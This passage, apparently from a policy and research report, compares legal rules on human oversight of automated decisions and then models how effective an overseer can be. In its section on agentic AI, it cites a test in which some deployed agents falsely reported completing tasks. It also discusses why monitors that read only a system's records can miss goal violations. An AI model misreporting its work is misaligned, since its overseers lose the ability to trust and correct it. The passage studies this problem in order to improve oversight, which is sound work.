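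The United Kingdom has already made the change the Commission proposed. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply retroactively. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles replace a general prohibition with a more permissive framework based on safeguards. Most organisations can now take significant decisions without a human as long as they inform the person, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data.

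The Act also puts the word "meaningful" into the law itself, so a decision now counts as solely automated when nobody was meaningfully involved in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying which cases do or don't count as meaningful involvement. They could in principle require a minimum review time, for example, which would be much harder to argue about than the general phrase.

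For now the detail comes from *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance published on 31 March by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the guidance's criteria for a meaningful review include training and the ability to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing or building the system doesn't count as meaningful review on its own, because that work comes before any real decision and can't directly influence a specific outcome.

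That last criterion matters for anyone who wants to rely on rules set in advance. An engineer who programs the haulage company's software never to reject an applicant because of a career break may protect more applicants than a tired recruiter does, but the ICO would still consider the resulting decisions just as automated.

A recruiter can also take part in hiring and still miss the most important decisions. The law firm Edwin Coe calls CV-screening and candidate-ranking tools a textbook example of automated decision-making. If the recruiter reads only the top 50 of 400 CVs, the software has rejected the other 350 applicants without human involvement, however carefully the recruiter chooses among the 50. In a draft impact assessment in May 2026, the ICO reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later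 in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow.

California defines most exactly what the human must do. Its privacy regulations cover automated decision-making technology, defined as technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to the National Law Review, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Under section 7001(e), human involvement requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

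The definition was wider in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), which also covered technology that substantially facilitates human decision-making. That draft could have covered software that ranked applicants for a recruiter, even if the recruiter made a real choice. Under the final text, a business with a qualifying reviewer avoids the duties altogether, as National Law Review notes in a second article. The law firm Manatt calls this a carve-out in *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring and lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must then give notice before using it and usually offer a way to opt out. For many decisions, they can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a person who has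 the authority to overturn the result.

The final definition gives a Californian employer a reason to appoint a reviewer but spend as little as possible on one. The words "review and analyze" require the reviewer to do some work, but they don't set a minimum time per case or a share of errors to catch. The UK's reform weakens this incentive because a company there can often automate a decision openly if it provides the safeguards. That may be more honest than a token review, but an applicant who never complains gets no human attention.

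### Rules that apply whether or not a person decides

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, and they can't avoid it by having an officer sign off on a system's output. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive covers systems that only support a decision, including cases where an officer makes the final one.

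The department's obligations depend on the system's score on a questionnaire, which the department completes before putting the system into production. The questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, contains 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The score places the system at one of four impact levels. Broadly, level 1 covers scores up to 25% of the maximum, level 2 up to 50%, level 3 up to 75% and level 4 anything higher. Projects at levels 2 to 4 must undergo peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

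Under the wording that the government proposed to revise in November 2024, a system at level 1 or 2 may decide without direct human involvement. At level 3 or 4, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a person must make the final decision. Departments should check these requirements against the current text. The directive's most useful contribution is the principle that human involvement should increase with the potential harm.

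Canada thus has a numerical threshold for when a person must decide, but not for how well. Whether a system reaches it also depends on how the department fills in the form. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points has its risk score reduced by 15%. With that reduction, a benefits system that scores 55% would fall below 50% and move from level 3 to level 2, where no person has to make the final decision. A high mitigation score can therefore remove the requirement for a person who might have noticed that the safeguards weren't working. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has also instructed departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the true one. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it means that not knowing the answer can lower the impact level.

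The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to publish the results of the questionnaire it uses to rate an automated system before the system goes into production. The department must also review the results on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The public can therefore see how a department rated its own system, but the questionnaire doesn't produce a figure for how many wrong decisions the officer should catch.

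The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires US federal agencies to follow minimum practices for high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The official's reliance on the output still matters, because an agency can argue that the output wasn't a principal basis if the official relied mostly on other evidence. As in the argument over SCHUFA's score, it is unclear how much reliance is too much.

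The requirement for oversight itself is close to circular. Agencies must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", along with a fail-safe where practicable. The practices around it are firmer:

- Before deployment, the agency tests the system in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and completes an impact assessment that supports the expected benefit with specific metrics or qualitative analysis.
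- A reviewer inside the agency who did not take part in development comments on the assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk.
- The agency provides periodic training and assessment, so that operators can interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks.
- Where appropriate, people affected by a decision get a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

The duty to assess operators is closer to a test of the overseer than anything in Article 14. An immigration office could give its officers old cases with known errors and count how many of the errors they find. But the memorandum doesn't say what operators have to achieve, and an office could also use a multiple-choice quiz.

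Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they follow these practices, and they must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency reports each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and normally publishes a summary of the reasons.

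According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the Department of Homeland Security's 2026 revision of Directive 139-08 requires oversight for high-impact uses of AI. The January 2025 version had also required it for AI used in significant or final agency decisions. The department still bans relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches and denials of benefits, but its chief AI officer can now waive any requirement of the directive, including its bans on particular uses, within the limits of law and government-wide policy.

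According to the memorandum, human approval isn't always sensible. A footnote gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately, which makes it impracticable for someone to approve each activation. The agency must still determine which form of oversight is appropriate. Time can also be too short for human approval with weapons and cars, for which regulators have written very different rules.

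### Appropriate judgment over the use of force

M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department must also build sufficient confidence in the weapons by testing them realistically and establishing training and tactics. The directive sets no numerical threshold for either the judgment or the confidence.

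The directive also doesn't require a human in the loop. A commentary in War on the Rocks points out that it doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, and argues that talk of a loop wrongly suggests continuous oversight, which even existing conventional weapons don't have. On this view, the important judgment comes before deployment, when a commander authorises force. But in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official claimed that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. If officials and commentators can't agree on the human's role, an investigator would struggle to establish that judgment in a particular attack fell below the appropriate level.

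The directive is flexible for sound reasons. The operator of a system that shoots down incoming rockets may have seconds to act, while the operator of a drone searching for a vehicle may have hours. The hazard also varies, from hitting the wrong object to causing civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and judging proportionality is a legal and moral matter with no agreed unit. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to be adaptable to new technologies. These differences in time and hazard explain why the directive has no single number, but the department could still require each weapon programme to write down how much time an operator will have, what information they will see and which errors they should be able to prevent.

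The text is now under revision. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews afterwards. The new version was still not public in late September, according to *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Citing the Washington Post's anonymous sources, the article also reported that UN negotiators had dropped a provision for humans to review AI-selected targets before an attack. The US Senate's defence bill would require appropriate levels of human judgment when the military uses AI to plan attacks, but NOTUS notes that it doesn't specify what that judgment would look like.

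### Ten seconds to take the wheel

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping. A car with such a system steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A 2022 amendment raised the system's speed limit from 60 km/h to 130 km/h. The driver may stop watching the road but has to remain able to take over.

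The regulation specifies this human role step by step. The car checks that the driver is present and available, using at least two separate signs, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls. If it hasn't confirmed this within the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a request to take over. It also issues this request when it approaches the end of the motorway or meets conditions it can't handle. The request must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins to slow to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before slowing, but it may start sooner after a severe failure.

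At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds, so the driver can't be the protection against a sudden collision. The regulation gives that task to the software. When another vehicle cuts in, for example, the car must avoid a crash as long as the time to collision satisfies

$$TTC > \frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{rel}$ is how much faster the car is travelling than the vehicle ahead. If the difference is 10 metres per second, the car has to cope with any gap longer than about 1.2 seconds. The driver gets the slower job of resuming control, which a person could plausibly do. Experiments on takeover can show how well drivers actually do it.

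These numbers are possible because the task is narrow. The driver has to resume control of one car on one kind of road, whereas "appropriate judgment" has to cover every weapon and "meaningful involvement" has to cover every decision from loans to dismissals. Engineers also know in advance that the car will reach the end of its operating conditions, and they can calculate how far it will travel before the driver takes over. The driver's response is measurable too, because sensors can detect within a fraction of a second whether the driver has taken the wheel. Software can just as easily record a recruiter clicking "approve", but the click is almost no evidence of whether the ranking was right.

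The car can also stop itself if the driver fails to respond. Regulators therefore didn't need to decide what share of drivers must respond in time, a number that would have been far harder to defend. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, but it's a defined outcome that engineers can test. There is no such fallback when a person fails to correct a hiring decision, still less when they fail to stop a misdirected missile.

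Even here, meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee a safe takeover. The manufacturer must allow the driver at least 10 seconds, but a driver who grabs the wheel after three seconds and swerves into the next lane has also responded in time. An employer or benefits office could easily copy this approach by setting a minimum reading time or a deadline for appeals. Either would be better than nothing, but the organization would still need evidence that reviewers who meet the time limit also correct errors.

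### The rules compared

| Rule | Purpose of the human role | What the person must be able to do | Threshold | Who must show evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | None stated for the reviewer | Understand and change the decision, considering all relevant data | "Solely" automated; under SCHUFA, "draws strongly" | The organisation responsible for the data |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | None stated for the reviewer | Take a meaningful part in the decision; intervene on request | "Meaningful", with ministers able to specify cases | The organisation responsible for the data |
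| California's regulations | None stated for the reviewer | Interpret the output, analyse it with other information, change the decision | All three elements, with no accuracy level | The business |
| Canada's directive | Lower risk and better decisions overall, not specific to the officer | At higher levels, intervene at set points and make the final decision | Impact score determines when a person must decide | The department, which publishes its assessment |
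| US memorandum M-25-21 | Manage risks to rights and safety | Interpret and act on outputs; review appeals | "Suitable" oversight, with no figure | The agency, which reports to the Office of Management and Budget |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Human judgment over the use of force | Exercise that judgment as a commander or operator | "Appropriate levels", with no figure | The Defense Department, through testing and review |
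| UN Regulation 157 | Resume driving when the system reaches its limits | Stay available and take the controls | Normally at least 10 seconds before the car starts its own stop | The manufacturer, to the authority that approves the vehicle |

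## Conceptual work on what oversight is for

Three of the seven rules compared above give no purpose for the human reviewer, and only the driving regulation gives the person a narrowly defined task. Philosophers, psychologists and legal scholars have tried to work out what purposes oversight could serve and what an overseer needs to achieve them. An invented case helps show where their answers differ. A benefits agency uses software to check whether people who receive a disability benefit still qualify. If the software recommends stopping a payment, a reviewer meets the claimant, listens to their account and decides.

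### The candidate objectives

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes risk mitigation as the main objective of oversight. On this view, the reviewer's job is to prevent harms such as cutting off someone who still qualifies. The paper acknowledges that other accounts could put a different objective first, such as accuracy, trustworthiness, human autonomy or accountability.

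According to Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg gave a similar list at the Dagstuhl seminar: risk mitigation, trustworthy AI systems, human agency and autonomy, human-centred AI, and accountability. She also pointed out that the AI Act's concept of oversight is much narrower, since it covers only some of the activities that can serve these objectives.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles for a person in an automated decision. An online summary of the paper explains four. In a corrective role, the person fixes errors, counteracts bias or adapts a general recommendation to a particular situation. In a resilience role, they take over or shut the system down in an emergency. In a justificatory role, they give reasons that make the decision more acceptable to the people it affects, and in a dignitary role, they protect those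 people's dignity. The other five are accountability, stand-in, friction, "warm body" and interface roles. One person can have several roles at once.

Different people care about different objectives. The claimant has the strongest interest in being heard and getting reasons. The agency wants correct payments and decisions that survive an appeal. Its managers and the software vendor may also benefit from having someone else to blame. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that operators without adequate evidence, time and powers can become "moral crumple zones", people who take a disproportionate share of the blame. A reviewer who has four minutes per case and signs every decision may end up in this role, even though no agency would write it down as an objective.

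### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues derive four conditions from the aim of reducing risk. For the benefits reviewer, they work like this:

- Causal power: the reviewer can actually keep a payment going. If the payment system ignores the reviewer's override, the reviewer has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access: the reviewer knows enough about the claim, the software and the effects of each possible decision.
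- Self-control: the reviewer can choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can undermine this, and so can work so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions: the reviewer wants to reduce the risk and gives other people's interests suitable weight. A reviewer who dislikes claimants could meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm.

Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions are met, and that the first three also make someone morally responsible. If an agency withholds medical records that a reviewer needs to spot an error, the reviewer lacks epistemic access and so isn't morally responsible for missing it. It would be inconsistent for the agency to keep its reviewers uninformed and also hold them responsible for the outcome.

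The conditions are useful for diagnosing failures, but they can't show in advance that oversight will work. The overseer needs "sufficient" causal power and "sufficient" knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much of either is enough, because that varies with the setting. They also don't specify how effective an overseer has to be. Suppose a reviewer reads every file, can reverse any recommendation, is alert and means well, but still misses most of the software's errors. We could say the reviewer's knowledge was insufficient, but we would know this only after counting the errors.

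### What handover, error detection and synergy presuppose

The three aims in the Dagstuhl framework specify more closely what the overseer should achieve, and Gaube and colleagues attach different requirements to each.

Handover requires people to understand the situation well enough to take control safely. If the benefits software breaks down, reviewers need to know which claims it has already processed and how to assess the rest without it. They don't need to be more accurate than the software, and as long as something alerts them to the breakdown, they don't need to judge whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

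Error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can spot them, and whether the available interventions work. An overseer's skill doesn't help if the error is undetectable. For example, an excellent doctor could miss that the software relied on an outdated medical report if the file contains nothing newer.

Synergy, in which the person and the system together outperform either alone, requires the overseer to know when their own judgment is better than the system's. If the software is right in 92% of its recommendations and the reviewer alone would be right in 85%, the pair can beat 92% only if most of the reviewer's overrides are in cases the software got wrong. An agency that adopts this aim must count both the software errors its reviewers catch and the errors they introduce.

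### One benefits decision judged by several objectives

Suppose the software recommends ending a woman's payments because her latest medical report shows that she has recovered. She tells the reviewer about bad days that the report doesn't mention. The reviewer believes her and continues the payments, but a later examination shows that the software was right. The review gave her a hearing but made the outcome less accurate.

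| Objective | Did the review succeed? |
|---|---|
| Correct errors | No, the reviewer replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong decision |
| Reduce harm | No, although the harm was an overpayment and nobody lost money they were owed |
| Protect dignity | Yes, someone with the power to decide listened to her |
| Justify the decision | Partly, since the reviewer could give sincere reasons but they rested on a mistake |
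| Provide accountability | Yes, if the reviewer had adequate information and can explain the decision |

There is a serious case for holding the hearing even if it reduces accuracy. The US Supreme Court set out a balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a case about disability benefits. A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, criticises the test because it often leaves out how shortened procedures affect claimants' dignity. The review argues that institutions with this much power owe people a chance to make their case to someone who can understand what losing benefits would mean.

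One argument for the software is consistency. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes a dilemma for officials who apply public policy to individuals. They must follow rules to treat everyone equally, but also use discretion to respond to each person's circumstances. A hearing restores some of the discretion that the agency may have bought the software to limit.

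One decision can't show whether hearings reduce accuracy in general. Suppose the software recommends stopping 1,000 payments and is wrong about 80 of them. After hearing everyone, the reviewers correct 50 of those errors but also continue payments to 92 people who no longer qualify. Wrong decisions rise from 80 to 122. If the agency considers wrongly stopping a payment twice as bad as wrongly continuing one, the hearings still reduce harm overall. In this version, the right to be heard conflicts with accuracy but not with risk mitigation.

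If the reviewers saved only 5 claimants from a wrongful stop and made the same 92 mistakes, a wrongful stop would have to be more than 18 times as bad as one of those mistakes for the hearings to reduce harm. The agency would then need to defend the hearings mainly by arguing that claimants have a right to be heard.

The agency might try to avoid the conflict by letting the reviewer hear the claimant while the software makes the decision. But the Jotwell review cites an older Supreme Court case, *Morgan v. United States*, for the principle that whoever hears a case must also decide it. The arrangement would also fail under Sterz and colleagues' account, because the reviewer would have no causal power.

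Sterz and colleagues see, at first sight, no inherent conflict between their account and objectives such as accuracy or accountability. This seems right about the conditions themselves, because a reviewer needs power, knowledge and self-control whatever the objective. But a reviewer who has all three may still need to make different decisions depending on the objective. The account's "fitting intentions" are intentions that fit the person's role, so somebody has to settle the role first.

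Two of their own examples support this. In the first, a hiring manager has to reduce unfairness while inviting only the best candidates. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable, the manager can't do both. In the second, overseers have to file a report after each override. Overseers who doubt they could explain an override well may let a wrong output stand, so a rule meant to provide accountability leads to more harm.

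### Green's critique and the replies

These distinctions are of limited use if people can't do what the objectives require. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 enacted or proposed laws. The policies range from limits on solely automated decisions to requirements for meaningful human review. In the vast majority of the research he reviewed, people can't reliably perform the oversight functions that these policies ask for. As a result, when a human reviewer makes an algorithm acceptable on paper, agencies can adopt faulty algorithms and shift the blame for the results to frontline staff.

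Crootof and colleagues describe a similar mistake as the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice that an algorithm does something badly and add a person to compensate. They overlook that people and machines working together create problems, such as over-reliance, that neither has alone.

Green proposes a two-stage remedy. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency must justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposes. The justification must then receive public review and democratic approval. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency shouldn't use it even with human oversight. The agency also shouldn't build the algorithm into human decisions unless the evidence shows that the oversight works and that the algorithm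 improves those decisions.

This would put the burden of proof on the agency, which chooses the software and can pay for tests. But Green cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, so an agency that rejects good software because it can't prove that its reviewers are effective may leave claimants with worse decisions. Public approval also won't help much if the public sees only a general assurance that staff will review each case, so Green's remedy needs a stated objective for the evidence to address.

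Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. They point to studies in which people identified errors made by automated systems, and to designs that improved joint decisions. In one such design, the machine offers a set of answers that very probably contains the correct one, and the person chooses only from that set. They warn against dismissing human oversight before anyone has defined what would make it effective.

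Both sides can be largely right. Green's claim is about how people usually perform, while Sterz and colleagues specify four conditions under which a person would perform well. If agencies could rarely meet these conditions at a cost they would accept, Green would be right about most actual policies, and Sterz and colleagues would still have given a good account of effectiveness.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers are fallible and wants institutions designed around that fact. Baum and Laux draw on this article to propose several layers of oversight, so that an independent person can compensate for a frontline reviewer who is too close to the process. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns over days or weeks, and compliance oversight,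 which enforces legal and contractual duties.

Green defines human oversight as judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction, so his critique doesn't directly apply to the systemic layer. Someone who compares a month of benefits decisions might notice that the software often stops payments to people with fluctuating conditions, a pattern no single file would reveal. This is a plausible advantage, but the systemic reviewer can also be overworked or badly informed. Adding another layer because the first one is unreliable could repeat the mistake Green criticises, unless the agency tests the new layer too.

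### Whether the person who decides can also be the overseer

Baum and Laux argue that human oversight always implies a human on the loop. They compare a human in the loop to a gate that every decision must pass through, and a human on the loop to a switch that can redirect a process already running. They define an overseer as someone prepared and positioned to monitor a process and intervene to reduce risk substantially. They conclude that a person acting as an overseer is not a necessary step in each decision.

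The benefits reviewer is a gate, since no payment stops until they decide. On this account, hearing the claimant and deciding the claim are parts of running the process. The reviewer may also oversee the software, but that is a second role, and the two roles can interfere with each other. Someone who has approved the software's recommendations all week may struggle to notice a pattern in them.

Baum and Laux's proposal is too narrow to describe how everyone uses the word "oversight". Lauber-Rönsberg includes human approval of AI output among the kinds of human involvement that serve the objectives of oversight. The AI Act's article on human oversight also contains a rule for remote biometric identification that looks like a gate, because two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Baum and Laux acknowledge that they aren't trying to explain the Act's terms. Their proposal is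 better judged by whether it helps people design oversight.

The benefits agency can give one person the job of hearing and deciding claims, with dignity and good reasons as that person's main objectives, and someone else the job of checking samples of decisions for harmful patterns. The second person should send a doubtful case back for a new hearing or recommend a change to the software. If they reversed the decision after reading only the file, the person who heard the claimant would no longer be the person who decided the claim.

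### Setting objectives before an AI agent acts

Separating these roles is harder with AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps on their own and may never pause at a clear decision for a person to check. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research-group lead's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies and accepts or declines meetings, handling dozens of items per hour. It has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent disproportionately turns away students seeking supervision.

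If the group lead approved every action, there would be little point in having the agent. If she only reviewed overall patterns afterwards, she would find some harms too late. Baum and colleagues therefore argue that part of the oversight must happen before the agent acts. She writes what they call a *normative agenda*, which typically has four kinds of content:

- Purposes: what the agent should pursue and which purposes take priority.
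- Authorisation boundaries: what it may and may not do, for instance that it may decline meetings but not forward unpublished manuscripts.
- Considerations: the values and commitments it should weigh when no rule settles the case, such as her duty to supervise students.
- Escalation triggers: the conditions under which it must hand control back to her.

After the agent has worked for a while, she inspects its work and revises the agenda, so the agenda doesn't have to be complete at the start. She might realise how much student supervision matters to her only after seeing a week of declined requests.

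An agenda could contain a full oversight objective or only general values. For example, "Protect student supervision" gives a consideration without a level, while "Return control to me if you have declined more than a quarter of this week's student requests" specifies a risk, an action and a level. This invented trigger also combines the two forms of oversight, since she sets it in advance and uses it to know when to intervene.

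Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways this can fail: the person leaves something important out of the agenda, the system cannot turn the agenda into a form the agent can use, the agent does not comply with it, or nobody properly inspects the results. The provider must mainly answer for the second and third, while the person who deployed the agent must answer for the first and for careless inspection. Baum and colleagues hold that even if she did everything well, she owes an explanation to those harmed, as long as her role required her to guard against that type of harm. They separate this duty to answer from blame, which she can avoid with a good justification or excuse.

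Baum and colleagues also concede that a documented agenda and regular inspections can create an illusion of control. An organisation could produce both without changing what the agent does. Inspection would also still be a lot of work. An agent taking 30 actions an hour for 40 hours a week would take 1,200 actions, so the group lead would need software that summarises them without hiding the pattern she is looking for. Baum and colleagues say organisations should postpone deployment if current systems can't support this kind of oversight where it is needed.

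### What information the judgment needs

Inspection after the fact also depends on whether the agent's records are accurate. Baum and colleagues cite a test of deployed agents in which some reported that they had completed a task when they hadn't. Someone who read only the agent's report couldn't tell whether the task had been done.

Li and colleagues base their approach to design on this problem. They define *reference information* as anything trusted that a system's behaviour can be compared against, such as reliable labels or an authorised specification. On their approach, a designer starts by working out which reference information would settle the question and whether the system's record already contains it. Only then does the designer assign the checking to people or software, set its frequency and choose who has the authority to change the system's goal.

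In their central proof, two runs of a system leave identical records, but the system keeps to its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. The hospital in the first section had a version of this problem, because a scan that never reached the server could look the same on the worklist as one the tool had marked clear, and someone had to check a system log to tell them apart.

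The proof shows that such cases cannot be resolved from the record, but it doesn't show how common they are. It also doesn't show that a person must supply the missing information, since a sensor or a database can do so. Li and colleagues' claim that human judgment cannot be eliminated is about authority. They argue that people or institutions must authorise the goal of any AI system that serves human purposes, and any change to that goal, even if machines do all the routine checking.

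Asking the reference question first can improve the benefits decision. The file may be wrong about whether the woman has recovered. Her account adds information from outside the file, but the reviewer cannot independently verify it. A new medical examination would be a better reference. The agency could order one whenever a claimant's account contradicts the file, and keep the hearing because claimants have a right to it. This would cost more and delay some decisions, but accuracy would no longer depend on the reviewer's impression of the claimant.

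### What conceptual work cannot settle

An oversight objective needs a specific level to meet, and none of these accounts supplies one. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" knowledge, and Baum and Laux require the overseer to reduce risk "substantially". Baum and Laux explain that "safe enough" has no ground truth, which suggests that a better definition wouldn't solve the problem. Someone has to decide how many overpayments to accept to prevent one person from wrongly losing their income. Li and colleagues likewise leave it to society to judge whether the goal people set for a system is legitimate. Green's democratic review is one way to make such choices, though an elected body could still choose badly.

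Conceptual work also can't establish how well reviewers perform. Even if the agency decides that a wrongful stop is twice as bad as an overpayment, it still has to find out whether its reviewers would save 50 of the 80 claimants or only 5.

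## Mathematical models that turn an objective into a threshold

Whether the benefits agency's reviewers save 50 of the 80 claimants or only 5 depends on how well they can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one and on how much doubt they need before they overrule the software. Signal detection theory, a mathematical model from the psychology of perception, treats these two factors separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, where they argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, including both inaccurate and unfair outputs.

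### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

In the model, outputs vary in how suspicious they look to the overseer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look less suspicious than some correct ones. The simplest version assumes that suspicion follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve for correct outputs and another of the same width for wrong ones. The overseer chooses a level of suspicion, called the *decision criterion*, and rejects every output above it.

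The *hit rate* $H$ is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the *false alarm rate* $F$ is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects. The overseer's *sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. An overseer with a $d'$ of 0 can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all.

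In the first version of the benefits example, the reviewers overruled 50 of 80 wrong recommendations and 92 of 920 correct ones. That gives a hit rate of 62.5%, a false alarm rate of 10% and a $d'$ of about 1.6. In the second version, they overruled 5 of the 80 wrong ones and the same 92 correct ones, so $d'$ was about −0.25. Overruling 97 cases at random would have corrected about 8 errors on average, compared with the 5 these reviewers corrected.

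Moving the criterion changes both rates in the same direction, so the radiologist had to trade missed bleeds against needless treatment. Only higher sensitivity can improve both rates, and that usually takes better information or more skill. We can use this to check whether an objective is feasible. For example, catching 90% of errors while rejecting at most 1% of correct outputs requires a $d'$ of about 3.6, so an overseer with a $d'$ of 1.5 can't achieve it with any criterion.

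Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring case in which a warning tool shows the hiring manager how many words the software probably got wrong in an applicant's transcript. They don't set an error rate at which the manager should ignore the software's score, so two equally skilled managers could treat the same applicant differently.

### Where to put the criterion

Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, set out how to calculate the expected value of any criterion. The four possible outcomes are catching an error, missing one, rejecting a correct output and accepting a correct output. The expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The optimal criterion is the one with the highest expected value.

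Let $p$ be the base rate, the share of outputs that are wrong. Let $C_M$ be how much worse it is to miss an error than to catch it, and $C_F$ how much worse it is to reject a correct output than to accept it. At the optimal criterion, the expected benefit of rejecting one more output exactly equals the expected cost. With two normal curves of equal width, this happens at

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C_F}{C_M}\right)$$

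where $c^*$ is the distance from the midpoint between the curves. A positive value means that the overseer should need stronger evidence before rejecting anything. If errors are rare, $(1-p)/p$ is large and the criterion should be strict. If misses are very costly compared with false alarms, the criterion should be more lenient.

### An illustration with 10,000 outputs

Suppose a bank's software makes 10,000 loan decisions, of which 2% are wrong. An overseer with a $d'$ of 1.5 reviews all of them. Rejecting a decision reverses it, so every false alarm makes a correct decision wrong.

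If the overseer puts the criterion midway between the curves, $H$ is about 77% and $F$ about 23%. The overseer catches about 155 of the 200 errors but also reverses about 2,220 of the 9,800 correct decisions. This meets the objective "catch most AI errors" but fails the objective "reduce wrong final decisions", because the bank ends up with about 2,270 wrong decisions instead of the 200 it would have had without an overseer.

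The optimal criterion depends on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm:

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Errors caught, of 200 | Correct decisions reversed, of 9,800 | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 or 7 | 4 | 198 |
| 10 | 76 | 345 | 469 |
| 49 | 155 | 2,220 | 2,270 |
| 100 | 178 | 3,840 | 3,860 |

If overturning a correct decision is as bad as missing a wrong one, this overseer does best by leaving nearly every decision alone and catching 6 or 7 errors. Reviewing 10,000 decisions then prevents a net two or three wrong ones, which would hardly justify the overseer's salary. The bank would do better to improve the software or give the overseer better information. If $d'$ rose to 3, an optimal overseer could reduce wrong decisions from 200 to about 109.

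The midway criterion is optimal only if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, because there are 49 correct decisions for every wrong one. But it is better than having no overseer once a miss is more than about 14 times as bad, because the 155 errors caught then outweigh the 2,220 new ones.

### Why the objective has to state the cost ratio

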